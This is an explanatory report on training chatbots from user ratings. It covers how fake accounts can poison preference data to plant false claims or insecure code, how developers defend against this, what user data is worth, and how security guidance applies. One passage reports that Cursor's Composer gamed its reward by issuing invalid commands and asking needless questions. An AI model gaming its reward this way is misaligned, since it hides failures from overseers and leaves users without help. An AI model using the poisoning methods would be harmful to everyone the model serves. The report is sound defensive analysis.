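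But removing those pairs also removes any honest information they held. By Yang and colleagues' formula, this could change the average signal in the example by up to 0.0025, more than the attacker could have changed it without the defence. The actual loss may be much smaller, especially if the removed pairs resemble the rest of the data. The theory covers a simplified kind of model, and the researchers ran only preliminary tests on small models that it doesn't cover. They also assumed that the attacker reverses existing preferences, whereas someone with a rating button adds new examples.

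Other attacks show that the influence of the changed labels matters as well as their number. *SAFER* (2025) cites one that changed only 0.3% of preference labels and got past conventional defences. The paper proposes finding the features in the reward model that respond to safety, and using them to identify the most influential labels.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* presents a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and gives more weight to labels on which annotators agree. The method outperformed widely used training methods in the researchers' tests. However, it needs several people to judge the same answer, which rarely happens in a private chat. If a developer did show one answer to many users, an attacker with enough accounts could fake the agreement.

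### Honest people who look unusual

A patient attacker can look more normal than an honest person with unusual views. Suppose an attacker's account gives 45 honest ratings and five false ones, and a filter flags only the false ones, or 10% of the total. The same filter might flag 30% of the ratings from an honest user who speaks a minority dialect or knows a specialised subject well. Any limit on the share of flagged ratings that is strict enough to remove the attacker's account would also remove the honest user's.

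Removing annotators can change the result even when none of them are attackers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how consistently annotators judged whether prompts were harmful. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 0–100 scale, and filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Neither "bad annotators" nor particular demographic groups fully explained the inconsistency. A developer who used such a filter to remove attackers might therefore also change what the model learns to treat as harmful.

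According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic chose not to filter its paid annotators by agreement in a 2022 project, although it banned a few whose work was very poor. It selected people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Not filtering by agreement protects unusual opinions, but it is easier with paid workers the company has chosen than with anonymous users.

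Some real users also exaggerate their preferences to get the model they want. A person who prefers slightly shorter answers might give every long one a thumbs-down, however good it is. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a training method meant to resist such misreporting without paying people to be truthful.

### Testing the new model for planted claims

The attacks by Hilel and colleagues showed that general tests are a poor way to find a planted claim. The developer has to ask the model about that specific claim, usually without knowing what the attacker planted.

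A developer could use the feedback to find names and claims that are common in the latest ratings but rare in older data, and then ask both the old and new models about them. Two-answer questions would be best for finding false facts, but the developer would also need to ask the model to write programs, in case the attacker had planted insecure code. Hilel and colleagues did not test this procedure as a defence.

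These tests would miss a claim that appeared too rarely to attract attention, or one that the model repeated only after an unusual phrase. A developer could also train a second version of the model without the new user feedback and compare the two. This would make any difference easier to trace to the feedback, but the developer would have to pay for another training run.

Promptfoo, which publishes guidance on AI security, recommends keeping trusted tests for each subject area and comparing both the reward model and the final model before accepting an update. It does not report how well this works. Testing the reward model could save time, because the developer can check whether it scores a false answer above a true one before using it to train another model.

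### Keeping records so that the damage can be undone

A developer that discovers the attacker's 50 accounts after release needs to know which examples they submitted and which models were trained on those examples. Promptfoo recommends keeping tamper-evident versions of the feedback, the reward model and the training settings, and limiting who can change them. This is standard advice, and Promptfoo doesn't measure how much it speeds up recovery.

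Such records are harder to keep when a developer disconnects feedback from users' accounts to protect their privacy, as Anthropic and Google do. A developer could replace each user's name with a random code, so it could still group an account's examples and delete them together. The code would not make the data anonymous, because a long series of conversations can reveal who wrote them.

A slow attack also makes retraining the model more expensive and returning to an earlier version less practical. If the developer finds the attacker's accounts after six months, it may already have released several models, each built on the one before, and the last clean version may be too old to use again.

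## What is user data worth to a developer?

Defences against malicious feedback usually discard some honest feedback too, so a developer needs to know how much the honest feedback is worth. Published results suggest it is worth a fair amount. Meta more than halved one chatbot's share of bad answers after training it on conversations with the public, and the code editor Cursor has updated a model several times a day using its users' reactions. But these figures come from the companies themselves, and they rarely separate the value of ratings from the value of other data users supply.

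### What Meta gained from BlenderBot 3

Xu, Ju and colleagues trained BlenderBot 3x on the public's conversations with its predecessor, BlenderBot 3 (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023). They had over 353,000 conversations and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback.

They analysed about 228,000 of the conversations and counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure, which they call relatively arbitrary, 26% were adversarial. Paid workers judged 46% of users' messages in those conversations to be good, compared with 75% in the rest. The gap was smaller for the chatbot's answers, of which 77% were good in adversarial conversations and 86% in the others.

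The researchers first trained a reward model to tell good messages from bad ones, using the public's ratings, labels from paid workers and some existing safety data. The reward model then labelled the chatbot's past answers, and the researchers trained the chatbot to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. In later rounds, the improved chatbot wrote new answers, the reward model labelled them, and training continued.

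The researchers compared this method with simpler ones on a small version of the chatbot. Each version that used the BlenderBot conversations also used the public datasets in the second row.

| Data added to the training | Answers the reward model scored as good | Word overlap with experts' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| Everything users wrote | 79.0% | 15.3 |
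| Everything the chatbot wrote | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Answers with users' own ratings | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Answers labelled by a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Answers labelled by the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

The reward model's scores overstate the results in the last two rows, because the same model labelled their training data. Overlap with answers from members of the research lab is a more independent measure. It rose only slightly in those rows, and it fell when the researchers trained directly on users' ratings. The ratings were more useful when a reward model learned from them and then labelled answers that nobody had rated.

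Three rounds of this training on the full-sized chatbot raised the share of answers that paid workers called good from 85.3% to 94.4%. The test used 213 conversations that the researchers considered safe, so it doesn't show how the new chatbot handles abuse. The public also seemed to like it better. In 957 conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its answers, compared with 2.12% for the old version.

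This is good evidence that a developer can benefit from opening a chatbot to the public, even when a quarter of the conversations are hostile. It is weaker evidence that rating buttons are useful, because the improvement also depended on paid labels and hand-written rules for spotting faults such as repeated phrases.

### Ratings compared with paid labels

Xu and colleagues also tested how well a reward model could judge answers after training on different labels. With 94,428 ratings from the public, it was right 80.7% of the time, or 82.0% after the researchers removed users whose ratings looked unreliable. With 22,928 labels from paid workers, it was right 88.8% of the time. Adding the filtered public ratings to the paid labels raised this only to 89.2%, and lowered accuracy on a separate safety test from 90.4% to 87.6%.

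The test favored the paid workers' labels, since it counted an answer as good or bad only when three workers agreed. A reward model trained on other workers' labels would match those judgments better than one trained on users' ratings. Users may also have known something the workers didn't, such as what they had wanted from the chatbot. Still, the public's ratings added little once Meta had paid for a much smaller set of workers' labels.

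Individual ratings were noisy too. Workers approved of 90% of the answers that users had liked, but they also approved of 82% of those with no rating, so a thumbs-up was only weak evidence that an answer was good. They also approved of 53% of the answers that users had marked "nonsensical".

Only 31% of users ever gave a rating, and only 19% of conversations contained one. The people who give ratings may differ from those who don't. In adversarial conversations, for instance, users liked 1.5% of the chatbot's answers, compared with 2.6% in other conversations.

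The mix of users can also change. Before the public launch, Meta recruited a small group of users through advertisements, and they were much less hostile than those who came later. After the launch and the press coverage that followed, many more people wanted to argue about politics or about Meta and its chief executive. A developer who trained on those later conversations without adjusting for this would have used data skewed toward what people say to a chatbot in the news.

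### What hostile users contributed

Some of the most useful data came from people misusing the chatbot. Meta retrained its safety classifier on labelled examples from the public conversations, and the classifier's score for detecting unsafe messages in such conversations rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The old score was low partly because the old classifier had been running during those conversations, so the unsafe answers that remained were ones it had missed. Xu and colleagues say performance on standard public tests was unaffected, but its score on one of the four fell from 86 to 79.

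Learning from good and bad answers alone did not make the small chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe answers fell from 64% to 60%. The researchers then collected the situations in which the chatbot had answered unsafely and trained it to refuse politely in each. When they used a single stock refusal, the chatbot refused in almost every situation, and the share of answers scored as good dropped to 40%. When they varied the refusals and also taught it not to refuse in safe conversations, it gave safe answers more than 99% of the time, and 90% of its answers were still scored as good.

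A developer can learn what to fix from hostile conversations, provided that someone other than the hostile user decides what the right answer would have been. Discarding everything from suspicious users, as some troll filters do, would lose these examples. A developer could instead keep the conversations for safety work and ignore the users' ratings.

### Learning from accepted and rejected code

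Coding tools get a reaction to almost everything they suggest. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported in 2025 that the model behind it handled over 400 million requests a day. ("RL" stands for reinforcement learning.)

They wanted the model to make a suggestion only when the programmer was reasonably likely to accept it. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

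0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The model therefore scores best if it stays silent whenever the chance is below 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and other factors.

The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor had to release each update before it could collect data for the next one. That took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

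These figures suggest that programmers accepted about as much code as before and rejected fewer suggestions. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and they would accept about 30 of those (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49. On this reading, the user data helped reduce interruptions, which is an improvement for someone trying to concentrate.

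A keypress is also a crude measure of quality, because a programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. A missing keypress is even harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if the user had only stopped to answer the phone.

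### How Cursor's model gamed the signal

In 2026, Cursor applied the same idea to Composer, a model for larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company could use users' responses to produce an improved version as often as every five hours, with automated tests before each release. In a trial on users, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not say whether these are relative changes or percentage points, and gives no margins of error. The gains look small, but if they persist, they can add up over several releases a day.

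Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to issue invalid commands, for instance when reading a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained invalid commands, so those failures didn't count. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as bad examples.

The other method was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking the user a question. Asking is appropriate when the instructions are unclear, but nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary questions. Composer made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

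The broken commands show that discarding data can change what a model learns. A filter against attackers could have the same side effect if it removed every rating of some type of answer, because the model would no longer be penalized for bad answers of that type.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, since people with work to do will object when a model doesn't help them. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model". That is true, but only because it assumes the reward is accurate. Cursor's reward did not reveal the excessive questions, which the company caught by watching how often the model edited code. Users can also object only to faults they notice, and a security flaw like the one in the coin-flip experiments might stay in someone's code for years and count as a success.

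### Why developers don't simply pay people

Paid workers gave Meta better labels, but they couldn't produce them as fast as the users of a product like Tab. Suppose Cursor shows a suggestion for only 1% of its 400 million daily requests, and a paid programmer needs ten seconds to judge each one. That would take about 11,000 hours of work a day, or about 1,400 people working eight-hour shifts. Users judge the suggestions for free as part of their own work. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Claude users don't have to give feedback, but if they do, the company may use it without paying them.

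Users also bring tasks that a developer would struggle to invent. The public dialogue datasets did not improve Meta's small chatbot, probably because their conversations were too different from the chatbot's own. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. Microsoft says in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that it trains on chats with Copilot because real conversations are broad and diverse. Its models can pick up colloquial phrases and local references from these chats.

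Speed is another attraction, though it leaves the developer less time to look for linked accounts.

Developers have alternatives to user data besides paid labels. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes training a later model partly on artificial tasks and short written hints. One mistake among hundreds of steps hardly changes the model's final score, so the developers insert a hint at the point where the model went wrong and train it towards the answer it gives with the hint. Like a final score, a thumbs-down at the end of a long task doesn't show which step failed.

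### Does the advantage last?

A developer may value user data for its effect on competition as well as on the product. A better product attracts more users, who supply more data, which improves the product again. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) calls this data-enabled learning and examines when it protects a company from new rivals.

In their basic model, two companies compete for the same customers. The value of a company's product to a customer is:

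value = s + f(N)

Here s is what the product is worth without any customer data, N is the number of periods the company has already served the customers, and f(N) is the value added by what it learned from them. Learning eventually reaches a limit. If both companies have reached it and their costs are equal, the one with the higher s + f(N) wins.

Before that point, a newcomer with less data can still win if it has more left to learn. Suppose both products have a basic value of 10. The established company has already added all it can from data, which is 4. The newcomer has added nothing yet but could add 6 after serving the customers for a year. If the established company sells at cost, the newcomer has to sell at 4 below cost in its first year to attract anyone. After that its product is worth 16 against 14, so it can charge up to 2 above cost, and it recovers its loss in two more years.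 If it could add only 3, it would never catch up. (The numbers are invented.)

Having the most data today does not guarantee a lasting lead. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, list several conditions that make a lasting lead more likely. The data has to add a lot to the product, as it does for TikTok's recommendations but not for a television, which people buy mainly for its picture. It also has to keep adding value as the company collects more. A smart thermostat learns its owner's habits quickly, so a rival's thermostat soon does nearly as well. More data can stay useful for longer when the product has to handle rare cases, because only a company with many users sees enough of them.

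Chatbots meet some of these conditions better than others. They receive a wide variety of unusual requests, which favours a company with many users. But OpenAI found that heavy training on users' choices between answers did little to improve GPT-4o's science and reasoning, so this kind of data may not improve what some customers pay for most.

Rivals must also be unable to copy the improvement or get similar data elsewhere. A competitor could train on a chatbot's answers, since anyone can read them. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude this way, which suggests it takes the possibility seriously. Substitute data is easier to find for some products than for others. Hagiu and Wright say there are dozens of spam-filter companies partly because these companies can acquire user data cheaply. Their opposite example is x.ai, a start-up whose AI agent arranged meetings by email. Its founder argued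 that even Google, with all its calendars and emails, had no useful data for this, because none of it showed how people replied to an AI agent. A chatbot developer is in a similar position, since people can react to the chatbot's answers only after the developer releases it.

Data also loses value with age. Cursor is an extreme case, because its training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, and each version may last only a few hours. An old collection of accepted suggestions would be of limited use to a rival, or to Cursor itself. Cursor's advantage is that it receives millions of new reactions every day. Radsch (2026) similarly argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that market power in generative AI now comes increasingly from shaping what data people will produce in future, and less from owning large datasets.

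Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning that benefits all customers from learning that benefits only the customer who supplied the data. Training on ratings is the first kind, and an assistant's memory is the second. Memory doesn't help a company attract new users, but it makes existing ones less likely to leave, because another assistant would have to learn about them from the beginning. So a developer has a commercial reason to offer memory even if it never trains on the stored notes. According to Hagiu and Wright, a company is best protected from competitors when it has both kinds of learning.

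This theory about markets explains why a company might collect user data before it knows exactly what the data is worth, since waiting could let a rival learn first. It doesn't measure how much user data has helped any chatbot company.

### What the main assistants collect by default

The rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that their developers want this data. All three developers can train on consumers' conversations, and a rating can make a conversation available for training even after the user has opted out.

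| Assistant | Ordinary conversations | How to opt out | If the user then rates an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out | Data controls or the privacy portal | OpenAI may train on the entire conversation |
| Claude | Anthropic may train on them unless the user opts out; new users choose at sign-up | Privacy settings | Anthropic stores the entire conversation and may train on it |
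| Gemini | Google trains on them while "Keep activity" is on | Turn off "Keep activity" | Google receives the last 24 hours of chats and may train on them |

According to HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection*, Gemini saves chats by default. But Google does not use audio, video or shared screens from Gemini Live, the spoken version, to improve its services unless the user turns that on or sends feedback.

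Microsoft also trains on Copilot conversations, and Microsoft lets consumers opt out at any time.

Until it changed its policy in 2025, Anthropic trained on ordinary chats only if users had switched this on (Wheeler, 2025: *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic said the data would improve its models' coding, analysis and reasoning and make its safety systems more accurate, but it gave no figures. Existing users had until 8 October to allow or refuse training if they wanted to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they refuse.

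Opting out of training can mean losing features. When a Gemini user turns off "Keep activity", the setting that permits training, Google also disconnects some apps, including Google Workspace, and the user can no longer have Gemini carry out tasks in a remote browser. To keep a single sensitive conversation out of training, users can turn to the temporary or incognito mode that all three assistants offer.

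Businesses get better terms than consumers. Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial services, and OpenAI also excludes business data from training by default. Business conversations probably contain some of the most valuable professional tasks, so the companies are giving up useful data to win customers who insist on confidentiality.

The rule about ratings has a sensible purpose, because a developer can't learn much from a thumbs-down without seeing the answer and what led to it. But it may also affect who gives ratings. A careful user who has opted out and knows the rule may not rate an answer about their health or their employer, while an attacker who made up the conversation reveals nothing private by sending it.

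## When is a data-collection feature worth the exposure?

A data-collection feature is worth having if its benefits outweigh the harm attackers are likely to do through it. By a rough calculation, a public echo command fails this test and a memory kept for one user passes it. Training a shared model on ratings passes if attacks rarely succeed, but nobody has published a measurement of how often they do.

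Developers have to decide for themselves whether a data-collection feature is worth the exposure. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) deliberately leave open how an organisation should decide whether to build or use a system that attackers may target. They also don't say how much risk is acceptable, because that depends so much on the application.

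### Value and expected loss

A feature can help the developer improve the product, and it can be useful in itself:

value = gain from the data + direct use to users

A rating button has almost no direct use. Memory is useful even if the developer never trains on it.

The expected loss over a year is:

expected loss = attempts × share that succeed × people each success reaches × days until someone undoes it × harm per person per day

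The count of days continues until the harm ends, which may be long after the developer fixes the system. OpenAI took about a day to replace its flattering model, but insecure code written by a model may stay in a customer's program for years.

If a feature allows several kinds of attack, the developer has to calculate the loss from each and add them up. A rating button, for example, can let in false ratings and can also lead a developer to open a conversation that leaks data. To compare the total loss with the feature's value, the developer needs to express both in the same unit. This is usually money, although money is a crude measure of some losses, such as the harm an insult does to a child.

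### Three invented examples

All the numbers in this table are invented. They show how the calculation works and are not estimates for any real product.

| | Public echo command | Memory kept for one user | Ratings that train a model for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the data, per year | $0 | $0 | $20 million |
| Direct use, per year | $20,000 | $10 million | $0 |
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 |
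| Share that succeed | 90% | 20% | 1% |
| People each success reaches | 2,000 | 1 | 500,000 |
| Days until someone undoes it | 0.25 | 180 | 60 |
| Harm per person per day | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Expected loss per year | $225,000 | $720,000 | $600,000 |

The terms multiply, so halving any one of them halves the loss. The most important term is the one the developer can cut by a large factor while keeping most of the value.

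For the echo command, that term is the number of people reached. The command is a game worth $0.20 a year to each of 100,000 users, and the developer learns nothing from the words they dictate. If the chatbot repeated those words only in a private chat, people could still play the game, but each attack would reach one person and the loss would fall to about $113. The true loss would be higher because some people would post screenshots, but the company's own account would no longer publish the insults.

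Other fixes help less. Deleting bad posts after one hour instead of six would cut the loss to $37,500. A filter that stopped nine in ten of them would cut it to $22,500, which is still more than the game is worth.

For memory, the loss depends most on how many days a planted note lasts. Each note affects only one person, but in this example it lasts six months because few people look through their assistant's notes. If the assistant deleted notes from outside material after a week unless the user confirmed them, the loss would fall from $720,000 to $28,000. Users would also lose some useful facts, such as a colleague's new address, but this would cancel the saving only if it made memory about 7% less valuable.

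Keeping each user's memory separate also greatly limits the loss. If 50 people shared each store of notes and a planted note affected all of them, the loss would rise to $36 million, more than three times what the feature is worth.

Attacks through ratings are rare in the example and seldom succeed, but a successful one affects everyone who asks about the subject. Letting each person's ratings affect only their own chatbot reduces the loss more than any other change, to about $1. But it also removes nearly all of the feature's $20 million value, which comes from combining many people's ratings.

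A less drastic change is to take ratings only from randomly invited users. Suppose this data is worth $15 million, which is $5 million less than the data from an open rating button, and the invitations make successful attacks ten times rarer. The expected loss from attacks falls from $600,000 to $60,000. The developer would give up $5 million to save $540,000, so with these numbers it should keep the open button and accept the risk.

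Invited ratings become a better choice than open ratings once about 9% of attacks succeed. If 40% succeeded, attacks on open ratings would cost the developer $24 million, more than the ratings are worth. Attacks on invited ratings would cost $2.4 million, which would still leave the developer $12.6 million ahead.

The decision about ratings therefore depends on the number with the least evidence behind it, because the published experiments used small models in a laboratory. A developer could learn more by attacking its own system. It could open 50 test accounts, submit ratings that support a harmless invented claim, and check whether an unreleased model trained on the resulting data repeats the claim.

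The 60 days are also a guess. OpenAI took three days from the start of the GPT-4o rollout to conclude that the update had gone wrong, and many users could see that fault. A false claim about one small company could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Where the calculation misleads

The calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts, but attackers choose targets partly by what they can gain. Suppose a false recommendation is worth $1,000 to a dishonest company, and an attack from 50 fake accounts costs $62. The attack is profitable on average if its chance of success is above 6.2%. If the product becomes ten times as popular and the recommendation is worth ten times as much, the threshold falls to 0.62%. A popular product attracts more attacks, and each success reaches more people, so the expected loss can grow faster than the number of users.

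Attempts can also rise suddenly. Someone posted instructions for Tay's echo command on 4chan five minutes after another user discovered it. An estimate of the number of attempts based on the previous six hours would have been far too low.

For the same reason, a defence may be worth more than the calculation suggests. Vassilev and colleagues point out that testing before release can't rule out every attack, but it can make an attack more trouble than many would-be attackers will accept. Some of them will give up, so the number of attempts falls as well as the success rate. Others may switch to a different feature, so a company that protects its ratings but not its assistant's memory may only shift attacks from one to the other.

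The expected loss from a rare, severe harm is hard to estimate. Suppose an attack through ratings could put a security flaw into enough programs to cause $5 billion of damage. The expected loss is $5 million a year if the annual chance of this is 1 in 1,000, and $50 million if it is 1 in 100. Experience would hardly help the developer choose between these figures, because the chance of seeing no attack in ten years is about 99% in the first case and 90% in the second.

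A developer can deal with this by limiting the worst case as well as the average. For example, it might refuse to train on user ratings of code that handles passwords or payments, even if the average looks good. This gives up some useful data, but the developer doesn't need to know whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

The calculation also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A pupil who is the target of an insult that classmates taught SimSimi may never have installed the app. In the echo example, suppose the developer collects the full $20,000 as revenue but bears only 5% of the harm, through complaints and bad publicity. Its share of the harm is $11,250, which is less than its revenue, so it profits from a command that does far more harm than good.

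Counting everyone's losses corrects that mistake, but it can still give an unfair result. A little fun for 100,000 people can outweigh serious distress for one child if the developer assigns a low enough value to the distress. People who reject such trade-offs would want a firm rule against features that let strangers publish insults about named people, whatever the net benefit.

### Ways to keep part of the value

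A developer can consider designs between an open rating button and no feedback at all. Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing designs on several measures at once, a method known as Pareto optimisation. They apply it to accuracy and resistance to attack, but it also works for value and expected loss. A developer can reject any design if another has the same value and a lower loss, or the same loss and a higher value. Several designs usually remain, and the method doesn't determine which of them is best.

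Using paid raters reduces the number of attempted attacks, because the developer can check raters' identities and compare their work. Meta got better results from paid labels than from about four times as many public ratings. At an invented price of $1 each, 100,000 labels would cost $100,000, far less than the $20 million in the example. But paid raters can't match the variety or speed of users' feedback, and they may include attackers. Vassilev and colleagues list training on human feedback among the stages that poisoning can affect, because developers may gather that feedback from many people.

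Opt-in testers use the product before everyone else, so a fault reaches fewer people. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give feedback before a launch. An attacker could volunteer too, so the protection depends on keeping the group small enough to check.

The attitude of the testers may matter as well as their number. Harvard's *Tay*, a commentary on a course blog, suggests that Microsoft might have seen less destructive behaviour if it had given its chatbot a different personality and asked people to help advance AI research. It describes "a small, productive crowd" as preferable to a large, destructive one. Its guess is reasonable, and the people Meta recruited for BlenderBot 3 were much less hostile than the public who came later. But friendly testers are a poor guide to what hostile users will do, so the developer would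 still need some people to attack the product on purpose.

A developer that asks randomly chosen users for feedback could train only on their ratings and keep a report button open to everyone else to learn about rare faults. Staff would investigate those reports without adding them to the training data.

The developer could also collect all feedback without training on any of it. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so staff can use it to find faulty answers and write better examples themselves. A false rating would waste their time but not train the model. This works best when there is little enough feedback for staff to read a useful share of it. Some exposure remains, because ratings may still influence which model the company launches, and a reported conversation may leak data when someone opens it.

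If a chatbot adapts only to the user who gave the feedback, a false rating affects only that user's account. Someone who dislikes long answers still gets shorter ones. But new users don't benefit, and the developer can't use this approach to correct faults that affect everyone. It may also make flattery worse for people who reward it, because ratings from users who are less easily flattered no longer influence their chatbot.

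For a general chatbot, combining these methods probably sacrifices the least. Users' conversations show where the model fails, and paid raters decide what it should have said. Meta used hostile conversations with BlenderBot 3 in a similar way.

### Learn in public, review first or collect less

In his post apologising for Tay's tweets, Peter Lee of Microsoft argued that developers have to build AI with many people and often in public. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI similarly wrote that its tests would not catch everything, and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for security in machine learning* quotes an official of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-security agency, who said that there can also be wider risks in not introducing AI when it is appropriate.

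But a company can learn how the public uses a product without letting the public change it. Microsoft could have put Tay on Twitter without the echo command and still learned how people talked to it. The GPT-4o case also supports public testing less than it seems to, because some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts before the launch.

Security agencies generally want a security review before release. In 2023 Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, warned of the dangers of adding security to AI systems years after building them. The agency and its foreign partners then published guidelines for secure AI development. ISMS.online's *How an ISMS can help developers follow the NCSC's new secure AI*, a summary by a compliance company, says the guidelines call for developers to release a system only after a security evaluation, such as an exercise in which people try to attack it. The Australian Cyber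 Security Centre (2025) tells organisations to work through the new attacks an AI system might allow (threat modelling) and to prepare a plan for incidents.

The main difficulty with this position is that a developer who waited for a review that found every attack would never release anything. In Lee's account, Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse and still missed the one that mattered. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* reports the NCSC's warning that checking an AI model's behaviour on every possible input can be almost impossible, because there may be billions of them. Vassilev and colleagues also cite mathematical results that limit what any such testing can guarantee.

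A review can be useful without finding every attack, though. Reviewers can usually work out how far a successful attack would spread and how quickly the company could undo it, even when they can't say how likely it is. They could have seen that anything Tay posted would reach thousands of strangers before staff could read it, without predicting the words "repeat after me". For an echo command, this analysis takes an afternoon and is enough to decide whether to include the command. For ratings, the attack's success rate remains unknown, so a small trial that keeps the feedback out of the main model makes more sense than a long delay.

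A third position is in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to limit the personal data they process to what is necessary for their purpose. This also helps security, because nobody can steal or poison data that a company never collects. For example, when a user rates a Gemini answer, Google could collect a few messages instead of the last 24 hours of chats.

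However, developers don't always know in advance what they will need. Meta would have had a much worse safety classifier if it had refused to keep hostile conversations. Deleting records can also help an attacker, and the NCSC recommends monitoring and logging what users do. Logging of inputs should stay within privacy and data-protection rules, as ISMS.online notes. A developer could keep coded account records for a fixed period to investigate attacks, and train on much less than it keeps.

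### What NIST and the NCSC advise

NIST's taxonomy, which is voluntary and sets no legal standard, describes three real poisoning cases involving Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files people submit. In the VirusTotal case, someone caused the service to misclassify one kind of ransomware by submitting many slightly different versions of it. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that the attackers in all three cases relied on the systems being updated after release.

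That is a good reason to be careful with continual learning, but Tay is a poor example of it. Vassilev and colleagues state that Tay updated in real time from its conversations, but the published evidence doesn't show this. They also date the Gmail attacks to about the same time as Tay, whereas the attempts Bursztein described came more than a year later.

Some operators have a strong reason to keep retraining their systems. Vassilev and colleagues describe software that detects attacks on industrial plants. A plant's normal readings drift over time, so operators often retrain the detector on recent data. An attacker can imitate a faulty sensor's readings during this training, and the detector may then ignore a real attack. But without retraining, the detector would become outdated and also unreliable, so the operator would need to check the new data and test each new version on known attacks.

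According to the taxonomy, standard performance measures usually reveal an attack that makes a model worse at everything, but targeted attacks, which change the answers to a few chosen questions, are "notoriously challenging" to defend against. The taxonomy suggests controlling access to training data, cleaning it and recording where it came from. It also describes "poison forensics", a technique for tracing a known attack back to the training examples that caused it. This technique would help only after someone discovers a planted claim.

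The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* tell developers to understand and mitigate the risks of continual learning, to clean the inputs to a model in use, and to log user activity. An earlier edition, *Principles for the security of machine learning*, also told developers to track and test models that keep learning.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC says developers must reassess security each time they produce a new version, which for some systems could be several times a day. Cursor has updated Composer as often as every five hours. At that rate, the company would need nearly five security assessments a day, so most of the work would have to be automatic. Automatic tests can check for known faults, but they would probably miss a new kind of planted claim, and human reviewers would have very little time to notice one.

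The NCSC also warns that poisoning and prompt injection can be extremely difficult to detect and mitigate, and advises developers to design the whole system with security in mind. This fits the expected-loss calculation, because a developer that can't do much about the share of attacks that succeed can still limit how many people each one reaches and how long the effects last.

The UK government's *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI*, which is also voluntary, lists data poisoning among the risks that justify basic security requirements for AI. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents supported the proposal. None of this guidance gives developers a threshold for acceptable risk.

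### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will legally require protection against data poisoning, but only for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include systems that score exams, sort job applications or decide who gets credit, as well as safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery. Having a thumbs-down button doesn't make a general chatbot high-risk. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have applied since August 2025.

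The European Commission's *Article 15* deals with feedback loops and poisoning separately. Its fourth paragraph covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and take suitable measures against any such loops.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains how this can happen without an attacker. A model's outputs change the data it later receives, so the new data no longer resembles what it was trained on. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system biased against a group of applicants. If the developer retrains the system on its own decisions, the bias may grow. Recruiters' ratings might not correct the bias, because recruiters may never see the applicants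 the system rejected.

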